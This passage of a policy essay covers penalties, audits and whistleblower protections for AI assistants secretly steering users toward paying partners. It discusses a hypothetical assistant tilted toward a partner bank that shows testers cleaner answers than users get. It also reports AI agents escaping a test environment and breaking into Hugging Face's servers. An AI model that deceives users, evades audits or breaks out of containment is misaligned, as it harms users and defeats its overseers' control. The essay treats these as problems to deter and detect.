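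The $15 million total includes any damages. If a court orders $1.5 million in damages, however it divides them among users, the fine should be $13.5 million. Polinsky and Shavell would also add the cost of enforcement. Suppose the 10% is a 20% chance of an investigation multiplied by a 50% chance that it succeeds. An investigation costing $500,000 would then add $1 million to the sanction, because only half of investigations end in a payment.

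The same reasoning suggests that a government could save money by investigating less and fining more, because a 1% chance of paying $150 million has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of paying $15 million. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Sanctions should also rise with the harm, because if a provider would already lose everything for tilting its answers by three points, it faces no further penalty for tilting them by twenty.

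### Harm, gain or a fixed sum

Suppose the partner bank pays the provider $80 for each diverted customer, or $2.4 million in total. If the chance of liability is 10%, even a $15 million sanction leaves the provider with an expected profit, because the expected sanction is only $1.5 million. The table compares four ways of setting the total sanction, assuming the same 10% chance.

| Basis of the sanction | Total sanction | Expected payment | Provider's expected profit |
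|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, with no multiplier | $1.5 million | $150,000 | $2.25 million |
| Harm ÷ 10% | $15 million | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| $100 for each of 230,000 recipients | $23 million | $2.3 million | $100,000 |
| Gain ÷ 10% | $24 million | $2.4 million | $0 |

The basic economic model accepts the $900,000 profit because it holds that society is better off when an injurer who gains more than the victims lose goes ahead and pays for the harm. That makes sense for a factory that saves $2 million by causing $1 million of damage. It is less convincing here because the provider's $80 is a payment from the bank, and much of that money probably comes from the savers themselves or from profits that rival banks would otherwise have made. The provider could also earn commission openly. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers would not count gains from harmful acts as social benefits,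 which would justify stronger deterrence.

But when sanctions are based on gain, even a slight underestimate of the gain makes the violation profitable again, as *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) points out. If a court thought the bank had paid $75 per customer, it would set the sanction at $22.5 million, and the provider would expect to keep $150,000. A provider could encourage this mistake by hiding the payment inside a larger contract.

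In a numerical example with a million potential injurers, Polinsky and Shavell assume that gain and harm each range from $1 to $100 and that courts can misjudge either by up to $1. Social welfare fell by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. Harm-based liability does better because of cases where the harm far exceeds the gain, which could include the mortgage example. If the provider earned $500 for each diverted borrower, a court could underestimate the $10,000 loss by 90% and still remove the profit. In the savings example the gain is larger than the harm, so a harm-based sanction leaves the provider with a profit even when the court measures everything correctly. The sensible rule for hidden steering is to base the penalty on the larger of gain and harm, and add a margin for error.

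Fixed statutory damages avoid measuring either one. At $100 per recipient, the provider owes $23 million whether each diverted saver lost $5 or $500. The total also depends very little on the size of the tilt. A one-point tilt would produce 210,000 recipients and damages of $21 million, 42 times the harm. A twenty-point tilt would produce 400,000 recipients and damages of $40 million, four times the harm. Fixed sums are useful when nobody can put a price on the injury, as with covert political persuasion, but they punish small tilts much more heavily relative to the harm.

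### Nobody knows the probability

The 10% detection rate is an assumption. If the true rate is 5%, the gain-based sanction should be $48 million, and if it is 20%, $12 million. A regulator could estimate the rate by auditing assistants at random. Suppose it examined a random sample thoroughly and found 20 with unlawful tilts, two of which ordinary enforcement had already caught. The estimated detection rate would be 10%, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%, so the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 3 to 80.

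Legislators could choose a conservative multiplier and revise it as audits accumulate. They could also set a higher one for concealment, since a provider that gives testers cleaner answers than users get has lowered its chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, argue that damages should exceed the victim's loss only where the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A provider that published its partnership and its holdout results would have little chance of escaping, and should pay little more than the harm it caused or the gain it made.

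Deterrence depends on how likely a company thinks it is to be caught, so a regulator that publishes how many assistants it audits each year may deter more steering than one that raises its fines without announcing it.

### Penalties that discourage looking

Large penalties give a provider more reason not to run a holdout. If the results would raise its chance of liability from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a $24 million sanction would rise from $2.4 million to $12 million. Companies in other industries face the same perverse incentive if reporting their employees' violations makes the company liable, as Polinsky and Shavell note.

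One option is to reduce the penalty when a company reports itself. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender with a 10% chance of paying $1,000 would rather report the offence and pay $99. The savings provider, with a 10% chance of paying $24 million, would similarly report itself if the penalty were below $2.4 million, so the discount has to be about 90%. With a 30% discount, the provider would pay a certain $16.8 million to avoid that 10% risk. The larger discount barely weakens deterrence, because the provider's expected payment is almost the same. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation, and savers stop losing money sooner.

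The discount must also cover private claims. A provider won't confess and pay a regulator $2.3 million if users can then use the confession to claim $23 million in statutory damages. The discount should expire once an investigation begins, because the chance of liability is then above 10%.

Leniency is less useful to a provider that has never looked for violations, because it has nothing to report. Courts can make ignorance more expensive by drawing an *adverse inference*, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Suppose the provider destroyed its logs, leaving the outside audit's estimate of 9,000 to 51,000 diverted savers as the best evidence. A court could use the upper figure, which would raise the gain-based sanction from $24 million to $40.8 million. Keeping the records would therefore have saved the provider $16.8 million.

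Existing American rules are much narrower. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records normally begins when the party expects a lawsuit. A provider that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, or never measures its partnership's effect, would probably not face this presumption. An adverse inference would therefore work only alongside a law specifying which records providers must keep and which measurements they must make.

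### Punishing a statistical fluke

If a regulator tests 1,000 honest assistants at the usual 5% level, about 25 will seem to favour their partners by chance. A $24 million fine for each would take $600 million from companies that did nothing wrong.

Such mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a company gains less from obeying the law if it may pay anyway. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, errors multiply the deterrent effect by

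1 − (chance of clearing a guilty company) − (chance of penalising an innocent one).

Suppose 10% is only the chance of an investigation, and courts then clear 20% of guilty companies and penalise 5% of innocent ones. The multiplier is 0.75 (0.80 minus 0.05), so the sanction has to rise from $24 million to $32 million. Innocent companies would sometimes pay the higher amount too.

For a large assistant, a regulator should demand much stronger evidence to impose a penalty than to open an investigation. It could require a gap of five standard errors, which an honest provider would show by chance less than once in three million tests. With a 1% holdout, a real three-point tilt would exceed this threshold more than 99% of the time. A badly chosen baseline could still lead to an honest provider being penalized, so disputes over what the assistant should have said would remain.

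Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that companies may avoid useful activities if they fear that courts will mistakenly hold them liable. A company that meets a safety standard could therefore face reduced penalties. A provider might qualify by running the required holdout and correcting any tilt within a month. The reduction should not apply to a provider that measured the three-point tilt and did nothing.

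### What current law allows

For a first offence, penalties under American federal law fall far below what the multiplier would require. The FTC generally can't fine a company for an ordinary deceptive practice under Section 5 unless the company is already under an order or has broken a specific rule. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

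Once an order is in place, however, each violation can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, a maximum the FTC last raised in 2025. If each of the 230,000 recommendations counted as a separate violation, the theoretical limit would be $12.2 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, but a provider that repeated the tilt would still have reason to worry about a large penalty.

Punitive damages have a constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. A $15 million total, with $1.5 million in compensation and $13.5 million in punitive damages, has a ratio of nine to one, while the $24 million total has a ratio of fifteen to one. The savers could cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), where the Court accepted that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect.

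European ceilings are high enough for most large providers:

| EU law | Maximum fine | Use against steering |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Available since August 2025, but the savings tilt may not cause "significant harm" |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Available since August 2026 for breaches of a model provider's own duties |
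| Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | Covers failures to assess and reduce systemic risks on designated services |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | Guaranteed only when national authorities act together across borders |

For a provider with €10 billion in turnover, 7% is €700 million. The consumer law ceiling could be much lower. If €500 million of that turnover came from the countries concerned, a 4% maximum would be €20 million.

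Authorities still have to decide how much to fine a company below the maximum. The factors listed in the AI Act include the number of people affected, the damage, the company's gains and whether it reported itself. The list doesn't expressly mention the chance of escaping detection, but fines must be "dissuasive", which leaves room for a multiplier to account for that chance.

### Orders to correct, notify, delete and monitor

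An order to correct the model changes what the assistant recommends, which a fine by itself does not, and it doesn't require an estimate of the detection rate. If a hidden instruction caused the bias, the provider can delete that instruction in minutes. If training caused it, the order should specify a result, such as a recommendation rate within one percentage point of the agreed baseline, and let the engineers choose the method.

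Notifying users can prevent further losses. In 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The savings provider could send a similar notice to all 230,000 recipients without knowing which of them it had diverted. If the partner's account cost each diverted saver an extra $50 a year, and a tenth of those savers switched, the notice would save them a total of $150,000 a year.

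The FTC has also ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the algorithms as well as the photos it had wrongly kept, so that it would not keep benefiting from data it should not have used. Deletion would be excessive for an assistant whose only fault was one line of instructions, but could suit a ranking model trained to favour paying partners. An independent body should first archive a sealed copy, because deleting the model would otherwise destroy the best evidence for users' claims.

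An independent monitor could check whether the tilt returns by repeating the inspector's comparison each quarter, putting real savings questions to the deployed assistant and to an archived version without the instruction. General reviews of a company's procedures are less reassuring. Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order requiring regular outside privacy assessments when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of users' data. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook added a $5 billion penalty and tighter oversight.

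Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That lawsuit concerns crime and violence by young people. Restricting development would be far out of proportion to a $50 savings loss.

Orders can also be short-lived. The FTC had accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of helping people generate fake reviews. In December 2025, it set aside its year-old order against the company after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation. A provider that expects a friendlier government to cancel its order has less reason to fear the penalties for breaking it.

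## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report

Employees can reduce the savings provider's nine-in-ten chance of escaping detection, because some of them may already know about the tilt.

An outside audit can show that the assistant favours the partner bank, but not that a manager asked for it. An employee might have seen the instruction, or a bonus plan that pays the product team for each new customer the bank gains. She might also know of an experiment in which the company compared the assistant with and without the instruction. The result could be as precise as that of the 1% holdout described earlier, and its date would show when managers learned of the tilt's effect. If training produced the tilt by accident, an employee might know that somebody noticed it months ago and set the finding aside.

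Insiders may also know only part of what happened. The person who negotiated the contract with the bank may not know whether engineers acted on it, and an engineer who finds the instruction may not know whether it changed any answers. Similarly, the outsider who found WhatsApp's hidden instructions could not tell whether the chatbot obeyed them.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

The best-known precedent is Frances Haugen, a product manager who copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents before leaving the company in May 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In October she testified before a Senate subcommittee.

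In 2018, Facebook started to favour posts likely to attract comments and reshares. Its own researchers later warned that this rewarded outrage, and staff proposed weakening the effect. According to an internal memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to do so broadly if it significantly reduced interactions between users, although Facebook did make the change for posts about politics and health. An outside researcher might have measured the outrage but could not have shown that Zuckerberg had considered a remedy and weighed it against engagement.

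Internal documents can also mislead. According to one internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers. A leaked experiment on savings advice would need its sample and baseline checked, just as an outside audit would.

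The SEC does not police harm to users, so Haugen's complaints to the agency argued that Facebook had misled its investors. Other authorities could act on the harm to users. In November 2021, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023, dozens of states sued its parent company, by then called Meta.

### How often employees expose wrongdoing, and whether money matters

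In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Rewards seem to make a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the American government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most widely available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But what employees risk by reporting helps explain why money would matter. Among those whose names became known, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly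 changed their duties.

In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested the common worry that rewards attract weak claims. They used court decisions that strengthened the False Claims Act's incentives in some parts of the United States. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined and settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra claims were not mostly frivolous.

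Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors and so exposed them to closer scrutiny. A three-point tilt in an assistant's answers may leave fewer traces than accounting fraud leaves in a company's books, so the 10% detection rate assumed for the savings provider isn't obviously too pessimistic.

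### Would current law protect the employee who found the tilt?

Suppose an engineer finds the instruction to favour the partner bank, and the provider has publicly promised impartial advice. Her protection depends mainly on where she works and how she describes the problem.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Would it protect her? | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Probably, if she works in the EU | None required |
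| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Probably, if she is an employee | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | None |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in Congress | Probably, if it became law | None |
| US securities rules | In force | Perhaps, if the provider misled investors | 10–30% of large penalties |

The EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learned about through their work. These laws include the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so the engineer could report the undisclosed partnership as a consumer law breach without mentioning AI. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that Act, and Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the extension. She is protected even if she is wrong,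 as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true. This helps her a great deal, because the savings tilt may not cause enough harm to break the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

The EU's AI Office has had a reporting channel since November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it. They can attach documents and then answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The inbox is valuable because a first tip rarely contains everything an investigator needs. A user with no professional connection to the company must use a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

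According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the whistleblower channel covers general-purpose models and the assistants that the AI Office supervises. If a company built its savings assistant on someone else's model, the engineer would usually have to report to a national authority. She would be wise to tell a consumer authority either way, because there are limits on sharing the AI Office's evidence. If she works in San Francisco, European law probably won't stop her employer from firing her.

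California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models, would be little help. It protects reports of "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The savings tilt costs users $1.5 million a year, far below the $1 billion threshold, and those losses don't come from a single incident. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer broke the law's own transparency rules, but those rules also concern catastrophic risks.

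The engineer could rely on an older statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as covering all industries and employees. It protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Reporting a broken promise of impartial advice would easily qualify. LawAI calls this statute the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at leading AI companies. However, it excludes contractors, and the state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws. That could threaten SB 53, but section 1102.5 would more likely survive because it is a general employment law.

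The proposed federal law, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover the engineer more directly. It protects reports of any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, which would include a deceptive practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. She would have less protection if training had produced the tilt and the provider had promised nothing. The bill also covers dangers that break no law, but only those to public safety, public health or national security, which do not include a poor savings rate. A company that puts an assistant inside a banking app might also try to claim the bill's exception for common commercial products with embedded AI.

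*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that senators introduced nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. There is no sign that any of these had become law by early December.

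Only American securities law offers the engineer money. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. But she would have to show that the provider had misled investors, perhaps by telling them that payments never affect its recommendations. The tilt brings in $2.4 million, too little to matter to investors in a company with billions in revenue unless the lie itself mattered to them. If the provider's shares trade on a stock exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect her from retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* mentions reports of securities fraud, shareholder fraud and breaches of SEC rules. The Act also lists wire fraud, which might describe a scheme to take savers' money by falsely claiming to be impartial.

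### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain the rules are for employees who deal with outside evaluators. The company had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

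The researchers described the events differently in an open letter and in posts on X. OpenAI had brought in METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was firing him for the way he had done so. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three also feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

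Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts who is right. A researcher can be sincere about safety and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce such a rule only against people it finds troublesome. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar messages from other staff.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the case as evidence that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August. But METR investigated because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI employed the people who could explain what had happened.

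METR is not a government agency, so California's whistleblower laws would probably not protect an employee who told its staff about a breach. The federal bill might not either. It protects reports to someone "working for the employer" who seems to have authority to investigate. A lawyer could argue that this includes an invited evaluator, but the argument is weaker if the evaluator is unpaid and independent. An engineer who told a visiting auditor about the savings instruction could therefore have less protection than one who called the attorney general, even though the auditor was there to look for such problems.

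Companies and evaluators could prevent some of these disputes by agreeing in writing, before work begins, on what employees may share and who decides doubtful cases. The law should then protect an employee who answers an evaluator's questions within that agreement, or who reports to a regulator that the company told her not to answer.

### What a better law would contain

A law that protects only employees would miss many likely witnesses. Contract workers who grade a model's answers might be the first to see a scoring guide that rewards naming the partner, but according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, changes to SB 53's whistleblower protections removed contractors. The federal bill covers contractors but not the staff of outside evaluators. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting anyone who has access to a non-public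 AI system under a written agreement. For steering, the law should also cover employees of the business that pays for it, since someone at the partner bank has a copy of the contract.

The law should cover reports of deception that affects many users, even if each loses little. It should also cover reports of breaches of state as well as federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill omits state law, although states have been passing AI rules faster than Congress. The engineer should be protected if she reasonably believed the provider was misleading its users, even if a court later rejects the FTC's theory of implied promises.

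An insider should be able to choose between reporting inside the company and going to a regulator. Internal reports can work well. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that companies whose staff used internal hotlines more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. That is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply have better hotlines. But a provider that learns of a harmful instruction from its own engineer can delete it the same afternoon. SB 53 offers a useful model for internal reporting. Large developers must let safety staff report anonymously, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter (text on FindLaw).

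Going to the press should be a last resort, but the law should sometimes protect it. The EU directive protects it if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces imminent danger. The American bill doesn't address public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if other channels had failed or if those channels were plainly futile, unless the information is classified.

An investigator should be able to check a report. The most useful tip would name the product and model version, quote the instruction or say where the company stores it, and give the dates and any test results. It should also separate what the engineer saw from what she inferred. "The instruction is in the savings prompt and went live on 1 July" is a much better lead than "management is corrupt".

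Keeping an insider anonymous takes more than a web form. If only six people knew about the instruction, quoting it narrows the suspects to six. The authority therefore needs to keep the source's identity secret even from most of its own staff, and to avoid revealing it through the questions it asks the company. The SEC lets people report anonymously through a lawyer and still claim an award, and the same arrangement would be sensible for tips about steering.

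Contracts can silence people before they report anything. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal bill would stop a company from using a contract to take away a whistleblower's rights, but an employee who doesn't know this may stay quiet anyway. SEC Rule 21F-17 goes further by banning agreements that impede reports to the SEC, whether or not anyone obeys them. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI.

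Compensation for retaliation should reflect what people in this industry can lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. The federal bill offers double back pay, but it is unclear whether that includes shares an employee has not yet received. If it doesn't, a fired engineer would get double her cash pay, or roughly her normal total pay, for each year out of work, and might still lose several years' worth of shares. An employee on a work visa could also lose the right to stay in the country, which back pay would not restore.

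### How large the award should be

At the SEC's rates, the engineer would receive between $1.5 million and $4.5 million from a $15 million penalty. If the provider had to pay only the $1.5 million it cost its users, she would receive between $150,000 and $450,000, less than a year of the median pay above. Few people would risk a career for that. Awards therefore work best when the penalty has already been raised to account for the low chance of detection.

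Rewards and penalties also affect each other. If rewards raised the chance of liability from 10% to 30%, the harm-based penalty would need to be only $5 million, and the award would fall to between $500,000 and $1.5 million. A legislature could set a minimum award so that smaller penalties do not leave insiders with too little reason to report. It would also need to deal with first offences at the FTC, which usually carry no fine from which to pay an award.

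Percentage awards give employees a reason to wait. Each year of delay costs savers another $1.5 million, adds $15 million to the proper penalty, and could add up to $4.5 million to the award. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. Its rules also let an employee who reports internally keep the date of that report if she goes to the SEC within 120 days. She can then give the company a chance to fix the problem without losing her claim to a colleague who goes to the SEC first. A person who designed the tilt should not profit from exposing it, though she might still deserve a lighter punishment.

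### False reports, private conversations and trade secrets

Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. An engineer passed over for promotion might describe an ordinary test as a secret deal. Under the EU directive, people who knowingly report false information face penalties, but those who make an honest mistake on reasonable grounds remain protected, which seems the right distinction. The volume of reports may be a bigger problem than malicious ones. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An authority should therefore check a tip before it imposes any burden on the company, and should not name the company until it has evidence of its own.

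Leaks of users' data are a more serious risk. An employee who copies 100,000 conversations to prove that an AI recommends a bank too often exposes people's debts and illnesses. She rarely needs to copy them, because the instruction, the contract and a table of recommendation rates contain no private conversations. If the investigator needs more evidence, the employee can tell her where the logs are and let her obtain them legally. The law could protect employees who copy documents reasonably necessary to the report, but not those who take users' conversations in bulk or publish them.

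The hidden instruction may well be a trade secret, but under existing law that is a weak objection to reporting it to an authority. Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU's trade secrets directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither would justify sending the provider's source code to a rival. It is much better to send the code to a regulator's secure inbox, provided the regulator limits who can open the file and records each time someone does.

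### From a tip to a targeted audit

With a tip, the authority knows where to look and needs far fewer answers to test the assistant. Checking 200 product categories for a three-point tilt would take about 3 million answers, as calculated earlier. If the engineer says that the tilt concerns savings accounts, comparing two versions of the assistant takes about 5,900 answers. If she adds that it affects only inexperienced savers, by six points, about 1,540 are enough.

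It also makes a positive result more believable. Suppose that 2% of assistants are tilted in any given category, and that an audit detects 80% of real tilts while wrongly accusing 2.5% of honest assistants of favouring a partner. If the authority picks an assistant at random and the test is positive, the chance that the tilt is real is

(0.02 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.025) ≈ 40%.

If a credible tip had already put the chance of a tilt at 50%, the same result would raise it to 97%. But the 50% is a judgement about the source, and an official who trusts her too readily will be overconfident in the result. A tip should therefore be enough to open an audit, but it should not lower the standard of evidence for a penalty.

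The authority should start without alerting the provider. Someone with technical knowledge first has to read the tip and decide whether the claim makes sense. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that California's attorney general was hiring an AI expert, partly for this kind of work. Testers can then ask the assistant savings questions from ordinary accounts and keep the answers. If those answers or the engineer's documents support the claim, the authority can order the provider to preserve its records, then begin the inspection described earlier.

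The order must not identify her. The authority could ask for every commercial instruction used in the past year, across several products, rather than naming the savings instruction, and send the same request to a few other providers. Regular random audits would also help, because a company that is inspected every year has less reason to assume that somebody reported it.

The authority should not close the case immediately after a negative result. If the chance of a tilt was 50% before the audit, one clean audit of this size still leaves it at about 17%. The authority should ask the engineer through the secure inbox whether the instruction applies only to certain users, or whether the provider removed it before the test. If she can suggest nothing more specific to check, the authority should close the case and tell her.
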